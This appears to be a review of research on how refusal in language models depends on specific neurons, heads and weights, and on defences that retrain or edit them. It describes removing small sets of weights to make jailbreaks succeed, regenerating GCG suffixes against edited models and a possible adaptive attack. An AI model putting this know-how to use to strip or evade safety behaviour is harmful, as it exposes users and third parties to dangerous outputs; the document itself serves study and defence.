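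An experiment on the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B could decide between the readings. If skipping a high-scoring layer made the model refuse fewer jailbreaks, that layer was supporting refusal, and the defence would be removing something useful. If the model refused more of them, the layer was helping the attack. Kadali and Papalexakis used an abliterated model instead, because a safety-trained model's own refusals would have made it hard to tell how much of the protection came from their method. But an abliterated model refuses so little that skipping a layer could change almost nothing about how often it refused, so their experiment could not show which kind of layer they had skipped.

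## Critical components: the few parts that refusal depends on

Refusal depends on LED's safety layers. Several teams have also looked for individual neurons and weights that refusal depends on, and some have built repairs that train only the ones they found.

A critical component is one the model needs in order to refuse, which makes it different from a component that contributes little to refusal. Suppose that the raw score of "Sorry" exceeds that of "Sure" by 3.0 at the first word of an answer, and that four attention heads contribute 4.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.6 to this margin. Ignoring indirect effects, removing the first head lowers the margin to −1.0 and the model complies, so that head is critical. If the second or third is removed instead, the model still refuses. Those two heads contribute little, and the fourth works against refusal, so all three look like better candidates for repair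 than the first. Refusal is fragile here because it depends on one head, but that head isn't weak. A team that trains critical neurons is therefore strengthening the parts that already contribute most, and it needs separate evidence that these are the right parts to train.

### Scoring weights and separating safety from general ability

Removing every weight in turn would take billions of runs, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, took a score called SNIP from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights. For a harmful prompt $x$ paired with a refusal, the loss $L(x)$ is the negative log-probability that the model gives the refusal. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ is

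$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

Deleting a weight changes it by its full size, so multiplying that size by the gradient approximates how much the loss would change. This product is the weight's score, and a neuron's score is the sum of its weights' scores. Wei and colleagues instead rank individual weights within each row of a matrix, although they call these weights neurons.

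A weight can score highly because the model needs it to produce any sentence at all, including a refusal. Wei and colleagues therefore compute a second set of scores on ordinary prompts and answers. They take the top $q$% of weights for safety and remove any that are also in the top $p$% for utility, their term for general ability:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

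Here is an invented example with four weights and one prompt of each kind.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on refusal | Safety score | Gradient on ordinary answer | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.40 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

With $p$ and $q$ both at 50, the top weights are A and B for safety and A and C for utility. The set difference leaves only B. If the four weights made up one neuron, its summed scores would be 0.85 for safety and 0.90 for utility, and it would look about equally necessary for both. Scoring whole neurons can therefore hide a separation among their weights.

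The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the effect. Deleting B raises the loss by about 0.30, which makes the refusal less probable. If B's gradient on the refusal were −1.5, deleting B would make the refusal more probable, but its score would be the same. A high score means that a weight affects refusal, but only deleting the weight shows whether it supports or opposes refusal.

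### How little refusal depends on

Wei and colleagues computed safety scores for Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat on 420 AdvBench requests, paired with refusals from the 7B model. They then deleted the selected weights and tested the models on 100 other AdvBench requests, presented unmodified, with GCG suffixes, and with altered sampling settings. Deleting fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights brought the attack success rate close to 100% in all three cases. For the suffixes and the altered sampling, less than 1% was enough.

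Wei and colleagues required the damaged model to keep an average accuracy above 0.5 on six standard language tasks, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. This condition is looser than it appears, because the tasks offer only two or four options each. Guessing would score about 0.375, so a model at 0.5 has lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing. A parallel experiment is more convincing because accuracy stayed at 0.58. In it, they split each weight matrix into "ranks", the independent directions that make up its output, and removed the part of the top six safety ranks that did not overlap with the top 96 utility ranks. The attack success rate reached 71% for plain requests and 97% with suffixes.

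The set difference step is important for preserving general accuracy. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores without this step also stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Probes did not isolate the critical parts either. More than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but deleting the best of these heads reduced refusal less than deleting the weights selected by set difference, at the same level of general accuracy.

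Wei and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores. This slightly improved resistance to altered sampling and to suffixes, while deleting random weights made the model less safe and less capable. They conclude that the low-scoring weights may undermine safety. The score doesn't directly support this, because a weight that strongly opposed refusal would also get a high score. The low-scoring weights might still help an attack, since the scores come from plain requests only. Wei and colleagues also note that suffixes optimised on the original model may not transfer to the edited one, which would be a simpler explanation for the improved resistance to suffixes.

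Another of their experiments shows the limits of protecting critical weights. Further training on harmless instructions can erode refusal, so they froze the top-scoring safety weights before such training. After training on 100 examples, plain harmful requests succeeded 94% of the time without freezing and 89% of the time with 67% of the weights frozen. The model can therefore stop refusing even when the weights it depended on have not changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training creates new pathways around them. Jailbreak prompts change no weights, so they also succeed with the critical ones intact.

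### Safety, utility, mixed and redundant units

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) offers a reason why refusal might depend on so few parts. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so. Li and Kim hypothesize that safety training only teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing requests, and gives it a few stock refusals. A small number of units should be enough for that.

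Their units are whole neurons and input channels. A unit's importance is the variance of its activation over a dataset, multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights. They give each unit a safety score $I_S$ and a utility score $I_U$, then sort the units into four groups. Units with the lowest $I_S + I_U$ are redundant. Units with the highest $I_S - I_U$ are exclusive safety units, those with the lowest are exclusive utility units, and the rest are "complex", or mixed. They set the boundaries by trying several pruning ratios, so the group sizes are partly a matter of choice. The table shows what happened when they removed each group. All figures are percentages.

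| Model and units removed | Share of units | Accuracy | Attack success, with system prompt | Attack success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, none | – | 58.3 | 3 | 18 |
| safety | 1.3 | 56.9 | 19 | 84 |
| utility | 13.3 | 42.7 | 23 | 48 |
| redundant | 14.8 | 55.5 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none | – | 61.2 | 2 | 29 |
| safety | 1.4 | 57.6 | 80 | 93 |
| utility | 6.8 | 44.4 | 16 | 24 |
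| redundant | 6.6 | 60.8 | 1 | 24 |

Removing the safety units, just over 1% of units, reduces refusal far more than accuracy. But on Llama-2 the loss of refusal depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. With that prompt in place, the model still resists 81% of the attacks without its safety units. Whether a unit is critical can therefore depend on what the prompt contains.

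Mixed units make up about 71% of Llama-2 and 85% of Llama-3, so most of the network serves both purposes. This helps explain why Li and Kim had more success with freezing than Wei and colleagues. They froze the safety units and the top 6% of mixed units, then trained Llama-2 on the instruction dataset Alpaca. The rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 7.2%, compared with 16.1% without freezing. Also freezing the rest of the mixed units limited the rise to 4.5%, but left little more than a quarter of the units free to learn.

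### SN-Tune

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, built a defence on critical neurons, called SN-Tune. For them a neuron is a single row or column of any weight matrix, in attention or feed-forward blocks. They measure its importance for a query $x$ by how far the layer's output moves when they switch it off:

$$\lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2.$$

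A safety neuron is one for which this distance exceeds a threshold on every harmful query in a set. This basic definition doesn't consider refusals or ordinary requests, so a neuron that mattered for all text would also qualify. It is therefore essential to test what happens when the neurons are removed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, switching off the safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2% and lowered the average score on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) from 36.5 to 34.8. Switching off as many random neurons raised the attack success rate only to 6.0%.

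In Llama-2-7B-chat, 77% of the safety neurons are in attention blocks. Safety neurons also seem to matter most in early layers. Switching them off in the first 10 layers of Llama-2 or Mistral, or the first 16 of Llama-3, nearly eliminated refusal. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, almost all of them would have to be switched off for the same effect. As with LED's edits, the layers' position may explain part of this difference. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based score and found many of the critical weights in middle layers instead.

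Safety neurons for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, from which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues infer that safety does not transfer between languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the few shared neurons matter disproportionately. On Qwen3-8B, switching off only the safety neurons that each non-English language shared with English raised attack success in those languages from 18.1% to 27.6%. When they trained the English safety neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals in several languages, not including Bengali, attack success in Bengali still fell from about 70% to between 12% and 16% on two benchmarks. Training safety neurons can therefore improve refusal in a language outside the training data, even though the neurons may be partly language-specific.

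SN-Tune trains a model on 50 examples of refusals to harmful questions, in a single pass, and updates only the safety neurons, about 0.5% of all parameters. The evaluation used plain requests, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as attacks, and compared SN-Tune with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Before | Circuit breakers | SN-Tune |
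|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8 | 90.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100.0 | 92.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100.0 | 87.5 | 13.8 |

SN-Tune is only slightly ahead of circuit breakers on the chat models, although it needs far less data. Its lead is large on base models. These results fit poorly with the idea that SN-Tune strengthens neurons that already produce refusals, because a base model that complies with nearly every harmful request has hardly any refusal to strengthen.

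Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (school science questions) rose slightly on all three chat models. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal. *NeuronTune* (2025), another method that adjusts safety neurons, produced over-refusal and worse text when it adjusted too many of them.

SN-Tune is also sensitive to its training settings. On the Llama-2 base model, one pass at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ left the average ability score at 31.6, slightly above its starting value. Three passes at a tenth of that rate left it at 6.8. After ten passes, both the ability score and the attack success rate were zero, as expected of a model that can no longer answer anything. If a little more training on these neurons destroys general ability, they are probably not used only for safety, even though switching them off did little harm.

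Zhao, Zhang and colleagues address part of this overlap with a variant called RSN-Tune, which aims to preserve refusal when someone later trains the model for another purpose. They identify "foundation neurons" by running the same detection on Wikipedia text, then train only the safety neurons outside that set. After training on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 41% of harmful requests with no prior repair, 38% if SN-Tune had been applied first, and 26% if RSN-Tune had. RSN-Tune didn't fully prevent the loss of refusal because too few safety neurons lay outside the foundation set.

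### SafeTuning

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, look only at feed-forward neurons. They measure a neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the length of its value vector. In each layer, they select the neurons with the largest contributions on harmful prompts and exclude those that also rank highly on benign ones. Wei and colleagues use the same set difference, but with the gradient instead of activation.

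To interpret the remaining neurons, they multiply each neuron's value vector by its average activation, sum the results within each layer, and decode the sum into words by projecting it into the vocabulary. The words include "Impossible" and "Cannot" on harmful prompts, and "Answer" and "Execute" on benign ones. In Llama-2, coherent words appear from about layer 10. Unlike LED's toxic score, this method decodes only what the neurons themselves add, but it still doesn't establish that refusal depends on them.

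The defence, SafeTuning, trains these neurons and the weights that activate them on 300 harmful AdvBench requests. The model writes the refusals itself while the researchers push its activations towards refusal. The only setting is the share of neurons that count as important in each layer, which was 3% in the main experiments. At 1%, the set difference left less than 0.1% to train, but safety still improved. Larger shares eventually worked less well, perhaps because more of the safety neurons also ranked as important for benign prompts and were excluded from training.

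The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and four attacks: GCG, PAIR, a template combined with a randomly searched suffix, and a role-play template called AIM. The baselines were a filter for unnatural text, two methods that add reminders or example refusals to the prompt, and SafeDecoding. On Vicuna-7B, SafeTuning cut the success rate of the random-search attack from 95% to 13% and that of PAIR from 66% to 5%. With SafeDecoding, the rates were 40% and 16%. SafeTuning reduced the success of GCG and AIM to 0%. Llama-2-7B-chat already resisted every attack except random search, whose success rate SafeTuning cut from 69% to 1%. SafeDecoding cut it to 3%, and adding example refusals to the prompt cut it to 0%.

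Zhao, Ke and Huang measured helpfulness by having a language model compare each model's answers to 200 ordinary prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. With SafeTuning, Vicuna's win rate fell from 61.5% to 54.1%, which is more than the "almost no drop" they describe, but every other defence lowered it further. Llama-2's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.0%. SafeTuning looks like a good defence by these figures, but none of the baselines trains a different set of neurons on the same 300 examples, so the results don't show how much the choice of neurons contributed.

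### From removal to training

Removing parts of a model shows which ones it currently uses to refuse. Training a part helps only if changing its weights can produce refusals that carry over to new prompts. Given enough examples, almost any set of weights might learn to produce such refusals. To show that the choice of neurons matters, researchers need to compare the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones trained on the same data.

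The main results for SN-Tune and SafeTuning have no such control. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did use random neurons when they switched neurons off, but compared their training only with circuit breakers. Later studies filled the gap. Qi and colleagues compared training a random 1% of weights with SN-Tune, LoRA and a method of their own, SET. SET ranks each weight by

$$\left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|,$$

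where $S$ is the average probability that a judge model considers the answers to harmful prompts safe. The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$ stands for how far the weight is likely to move in training, and takes the place of the weight's size in SNIP. They trained base models on 800 examples and tested them on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent after training on one of their two refusal datasets.

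| Base model | Before | Random 1% | LoRA | SN-Tune | SET | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 | 64.8 | 49.6 | 47.5 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.6 | 59.1 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.5 | 55.1 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 14.3 | 12.9 |

Choosing which weights to train makes a difference. SN-Tune does much better than training random weights, but only about two points better than LoRA, which selects no neurons. SET does almost as well as training the whole model.

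But Qi and colleagues used the same learning rate for SET and the random control, and stopped after 100 updates. SET picks weights that safety is highly sensitive to, so a small change to them should have a large effect. Random weights might need a higher rate or more updates to produce the same result. The experiment therefore shows that training the selected weights teaches refusal faster, but not whether training the random ones could teach it as well.

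A second control suggests that they often can, at least in part. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained either English safety neurons or an equal number of random neurons, making three passes over refusals in several languages. They tested the models on harmful requests in English and six other languages. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | Random neurons | Safety neurons |
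|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-x | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.93 | 5.12 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.60 | 9.59 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.86 | 19.46 | 8.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-x | 30.22 | 5.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.47 | 13.06 | 2.22 |

Although Zhang, Xie and colleagues call the gains from random neurons marginal, random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B achieved 83% of the selected neurons' reduction on AdvBench-x and 63% on MultiJail. The shares for Gemma are similar. Qwen3-8B was the only model where most of the benefit depended on choosing the right neurons. Without the random control, the entire improvement would have seemed to come from the selection. *SafeNexus* (2026), which studies multimodal models, also includes a random set of equal size.

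Selected neurons can be better to train than random ones without being critical to refusal. Qi and colleagues' results for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B are an example. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights by SN-Tune's measure barely changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, which was 55.0% with noise and 55.1% without. The little refusal the model had therefore did not seem to depend on those weights. Yet training them lowered the rate to 21.8%, while training random weights lowered it only to 46.2%.

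Li and Kim found something similar when they trained only redundant units, the 20% of Llama-7B's units that appeared to contribute least. On most tests, the model learned to follow instructions about as well as when they trained all of it, and it scored 13.4 on GSM8K, compared with 8.8 after full training. This shows that a unit can be useful to train even if it wasn't important beforehand. It doesn't show that redundant units can learn refusal, because the model was trained on general instructions.

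*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons with linear probes instead of by removal. The probes find feed-forward neurons whose activity predicts that a prompt is harmful. The method then groups neurons with similar activity and trains one shared update for each group, using no jailbreaks in the training data. Average attack success on text-only models fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, with about 0.4 million trained parameters per model. Wei and colleagues had found that probes on attention heads were poor at locating critical parts, so the success of training probe-selected neurons is further evidence that the best neurons to train need not be the ones whose removal would damage refusal most.

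Training only the critical neurons also doesn't make refusal less dependent on them. *NeuronGuard* (2026) instead suppresses these neurons during training, so that the model has to spread refusal over more neurons.

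## Weakness as a faint refusal signal: edits made without retraining

The parts of a model that produce refusals are still present during a jailbreak and may still push the answer towards refusal. On one view, many attacks succeed only because that push is too weak to produce one. Several teams have therefore tried to strengthen it by editing the model's weights directly, without retraining.

Suppose that a set of components adds $s$ to the margin by which refusal beats compliance at the first word of the answer, and that the rest of the model adds $b$. If a researcher multiplies the output of those components by $\alpha$, then, ignoring indirect effects, the margin becomes

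$$m(\alpha) = \alpha s + b.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $b = -1.2$, the margin is −0.4 and the model complies. Doubling the components' output raises the margin to 0.4, and the model refuses. "Weak" here means that the total $s$ is small relative to everything that opposes it. The components behind $s$ may contribute more to refusal than any others in the model, which is usually why researchers select them.

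Some evidence suggests that a signal survives. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied seven attacks on five models and found that jailbreak prompts strengthen components that favour affirmative answers and suppress those that produce refusals. The amount of suppression varies. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured how far jailbreaks reduce a model's internal signal of harmfulness by the end of the prompt. The reduction was large in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B. In Qwen-14B, one role-play template reduced the signal comparatively little and still succeeded 96.9% of the time. A harmfulness signal isn't the same as a refusal signal, but this model evidently complied with requests that it still represented as harmful.

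### Detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) developed a repair called circuit-guided weight scaling in *From Detection to Refusal*. They started from 51 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless prompt of the same length that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other.

A detection head is an attention head that responds to the harmful word. Its score is

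$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(A_{n,t}(x_{\text{harm}}) - A_{n,t}(x_{\text{neut}})\big)\right],$$

where $A_{n,t}$ is the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to position $t$, and $T$ is the set of positions where the two prompts differ. A head that gives "bomb" a weight of 0.30 and "model" a weight of 0.05 scores 0.25 on that pair.

To find the components that produce the refusal itself, Chu and colleagues let the model answer both prompts. At each layer they average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and subtract one average from the other, which gives a refusal direction $d_\ell$. They then project each component's average output $o$, recorded while the model answers the harmful prompt, onto that direction:

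$$c = \mathbb{E}\,\langle o, d_\ell \rangle.$$

The highest-valued attention heads are refusal heads, and the highest-valued feed-forward neurons are safety neurons. Because the direction comes from finished answers, it may reflect how the text of a refusal differs from a set of instructions, as well as what made the model refuse.

The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads. On most models it also multiplies the output vectors of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The edited model has the same architecture and runs at the same speed.

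To test whether these components work together, Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of heads, in order of detection score, or up to 3% of neurons. They left the refusal heads intact and measured how strongly those heads still wrote along the refusal direction. In all six models this contribution fell steeply, especially when they removed neurons. Removing the same number of random components hardly changed it, averaged over ten draws. Removal affects behaviour as well as this internal measure. Without the top 1% of the circuit, Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 2% of requests with GCG suffixes, down from 75%.

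They also used activation patching, replacing the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on its harmless twin. This removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts in five of the models, but only 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. Yet doubling only the detection heads' output raised Llama-3-8B's rate of safe answers under GCG from 72% to 97%, so in that model the detection heads probably support refusal by some route other than the refusal heads.

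Chu and colleagues removed random components as a control but did not scale up random ones, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of scaling depends on choosing the right components. The nearest comparison is with steering, which adds the refusal direction to the residual stream while the model runs and selects no heads or neurons. On three models, the average safety rate under GCG was 83% with steering and 98% with weight scaling, but the steering result depends on the steering strength.

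### Suffixes regenerated against the edited weights

Chu and colleagues report safety rates, the share of harmful requests whose answers the classifier Llama-Guard rates as safe (100% minus the attack success rate). When they ran GCG again, this time against the edited weights, the safety rate averaged 69.7% across six models, compared with 43.2% for the original models. They report that the edits lowered accuracy on four standard benchmarks by 1.7 points, but their figures for the individual models average to a loss of 2.0 points.

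In the table, "old suffixes" were optimised on the original model and "new suffixes" on the edited model. Over-refusal is the share of 1,000 harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refused. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Safety before | After, old suffixes | After, new suffixes | Accuracy change | Over-refusal, before and after |
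|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 99 | 98 | −1.5 | 38.8, 45.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 95 | 87 | −2.8 | 69.4, 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 87 | 62 | −2.0 | 31.6, 48.3 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 | 45 | 18 | −0.2 | 19.7, 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 89 | 70 | −4.1 | 18.8, 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 100 | 89 | −1.6 | 26.1, 35.9 |

(Another table in the paper gives 83 instead of 89 for Qwen3-4B, and the reported average of 69.7% fits the lower figure.)

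The edit keeps nearly all of its benefit on Llama-3-8B but loses most of it on Guanaco-7B, which gives unsafe answers to about a third of harmful requests even without an attack. On average across the six models, new suffixes succeed about twice as often as old ones.

The regenerated attack is still ordinary GCG, with one suffix per request and 1,000 rounds of optimisation. It is not an adaptive attack, because it makes no use of how the edit works. Someone who knew which heads Chu and colleagues had doubled could, for example, look for suffixes that draw those heads' attention away from the harmful word. The test also doesn't cover ADV-LLM, an attack that trains a language model to write suffixes. The edited Qwen3-4B reached a safety rate of only 29% against ADV-LLM, and there is no sign that the attacker had retrained on the edited model.

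Over-refusal rose in five of the six models. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but the rise of almost 17 points in Mistral-7B seems too large for that description. Their measurements suggest that over-refusal rises because the edit also strengthens the refusal signal on harmless prompts that look harmful. In Qwen3-4B, the refusal heads' average signal is 0.98 on harmful prompts, 0.36 on these borderline prompts, and about zero on school mathematics, so doubling it moves the borderline prompts much closer to refusal but has almost no effect on mathematics. Over-refusal fell in Llama-2-7B, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose from 11.6 to 18.4, so the edit may have disrupted its refusals along with other text.

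A check with a human annotator also suggests some disruption. On the same 100 answers under GCG, the annotator's safety rate rose from 68% to 94% after the edit, while Llama-Guard's rose only from 63% to 78%. The annotator was instructed to count incoherent and off-topic answers as safe. If the edited models gave more of those answers, that would explain why the two rates differed more after the edit, and some of the improvement would not be refusal.

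Larger factors make the model less safe. With a factor of 2 on both kinds of head, Llama-2-7B had a safety rate of 85% under the GCG attack. Raising the factor for refusal heads to 3 cut the rate to 53%, and raising it to 4 cut it to 5%, far below the unedited model's rate. A faint signal can therefore be amplified only a little before the edit damages the model.

### Steer2Edit: scaling only along the refusal direction

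Doubling a head's weights enlarges everything the head writes, including output unrelated to refusal. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes only the part of the output that lies along a steering vector $v$. Each attention and feed-forward block has its own $v$, which is the block's average output when the model refuses harmful requests minus its average output when the model helpfully answers harmless ones.

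Each head or neuron $i$, with output weights $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$, receives a score between −1 and 1:

$$g_i = \cos(v_i, W_i\mu_i).$$

A positive score means that the component usually writes towards refusal, and a negative one that it usually writes against it. The strength of the edit is

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho a,\, 0)}{\rho(1-a)},$$

where $\rho$ limits the total size of the edits and $a$ controls how few components receive one. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, a component that scores 0.30 gets a strength of 3.5, one that scores 0.10 gets no edit, and one that scores −0.20 gets −1.0.

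The edit adds $\lambda_i \hat v_i \hat k_i^\top$ to the weights, where $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector at length one and $\hat k_i$ is $W_i^\top \hat v_i$ at length one. Substituting these in shows what happens to the component's output along the steering vector for any input $h$:

$$\hat v_i^\top (W_i + \Delta W_i)\, h = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v_i \rVert}\right) \hat v_i^\top W_i h.$$

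Steer2Edit therefore also scales components, but only along one direction. It enlarges the refusal output of components that support refusal, and shrinks or reverses the output of those that oppose it, which circuit-guided scaling leaves unchanged.

On Llama-2-7B, Steer2Edit raised the average refusal rate under GCG and ADV-LLM from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. On Llama-2-70B, refusal rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. The trade-off was much better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images. Its refusal rate under text attacks rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues do not report any attacks regenerated against the edited weights, so these figures are at best comparable to the "old suffixes" column for circuit-guided scaling.

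The cosine in the score is essential. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with a raw projection, which favours components with large outputs, the refusal rate on Llama-2-7B dropped to 15.4% and accuracy to 4.5%. Their best edits mostly change a few attention heads in later layers and barely change the neurons, whereas Chu and colleagues found that removing neurons weakened the refusal heads most. Both findings can be true, because one per cent of Llama-2-7B's neurons is about 3,500, and their small contributions may add up even if few of them align closely with the steering vector.

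### DELMAN and EVA: writing in a refusal

DELMAN, the method that links harmful words to refusals, doesn't amplify an existing refusal signal. It writes in a new one, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out the harmful word or phrase in each of 200 HarmBench requests and writes five sentences that contain it.
2. The neuron activations at that word, averaged over the five sentences, form a key $k^*$.
3. With the weights frozen, an optimiser searches for a value $v^*$, an output of the feed-forward block that makes one fixed apology the likely answer. A penalty keeps the model's response to "What is [the word]?" close to the original.
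4. A formula gives new output weights that map each key to its value.

With the keys as columns of $K$ and the values as columns of $V$, the new weights are

$$W' = W + (V - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises neuron activity on Wikipedia text and limits changes to the handling of ordinary inputs. For a single harmful word with $r = v^* - Wk^*$, an input with activations $k$ receives the extra output

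$$r \cdot \big[k^{*\top}(C + k^*k^{*\top})^{-1}k\big].$$

The bracket is a number that is large when $k$ resembles the harmful word's key and close to zero when the two are unrelated. The edit therefore pushes the model towards refusal wherever $k$ resembles that key, even if the attack has left no refusal signal to amplify.

DELMAN takes its layers (7 and 8 in Llama-2-7B) from research on correcting facts. EVA applies the same edit to text models and extends it to models that accept images. For the image models, Wang and colleagues did compare layers, and found the best balance of safety and ability at layer 8 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 9 in InternVL3.5-8B. Both matched the layers they had borrowed for the underlying text models.

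The table gives average success rates for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR in per cent, with prompts made for the original model, and MT-Bench scores.

| Model | Attack success before | After EVA | MT-Bench before | After EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2 | 0.1 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
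| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

Regenerated attacks raised the rate on Mistral-7B to 12.2%, a smaller increase than on Qwen2.5-7B.

Sun and colleagues applied AlphaEdit, a related fact-editing method, to one feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7B and found that refusal under attack stayed almost unchanged, at 50.3%. They argue that editing a single layer can't do much because safety is spread across many layers. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because DELMAN succeeded by editing two neighbouring layers of the same model. The methods also differ in how they set target values, which AlphaEdit took from recorded refusals, whereas DELMAN searches for values that produce a refusal. AlphaEdit also restricts its edit more tightly to protect ordinary behaviour.

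Using the same apology for every harmful word also matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut GCG's success from 54.5% to 0.75%, while refusals tailored to each request cut it only to 21.3%. However, the blunt apology may also appear in reply to harmless requests. The penalty in step 3 covers only questions of the form "What is...?", so a question about how to kill a frozen computer process could still trigger it. MT-Bench and the other ability tests don't measure this over-refusal. The edit also depends on another model to choose the words. When Llama-2-7B chose them instead of GPT-4o, the edited Llama-2-7B scored 5.39 on MT-Bench instead of 6.31.

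Wang and colleagues found that keys for different kinds of harm overlap, and that editing for one kind often protected against others. The edits rely on the attack leaving a recognisable trace of the harmful word. PAIR rewords the request but succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time on the edited Vicuna-7B, so the trace can survive rewording. The text evaluations include no ciphers or translations, where the trace is more likely to disappear.

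### Why the signal must keep its sign

Amplifying the components by a factor $\alpha$ above 1 raises the margin $\alpha s + b$ only if $s$ is still positive during the attack. Suppose an attack lowers $s$ from 0.8 to −0.3 while $b$ stays at −1.2. Doubling the components lowers the margin from −1.5 to −1.8, so the repair makes compliance more likely. If $s$ is positive but only 0.1, the factor would have to exceed 12 to make the margin positive, and much smaller factors already ruin Llama-2-7B.

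Neither scaling method checks this condition. Chu and colleagues choose refusal heads and safety neurons by their output on plain harmful requests, and Sun and colleagues also score components by their average behaviour without a jailbreak. The detection score depends only on where a head attends, not on the refusal direction. The edit then multiplies whatever the component writes, whether that pushes the model toward refusal or away from it.

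*HARC* (2026) shows that attacks differ in this respect. It measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal separately while models read the prompt. DAN, a role-play template, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR drove the harmfulness signal below zero while the refusal signal remained active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals until the prompt looked much like a harmless one. Amplifying the response to harmful words could plausibly help against DAN, but CodeAttack leaves little of that response to amplify, and against PAIR the edit could amplify a signal with the wrong sign.

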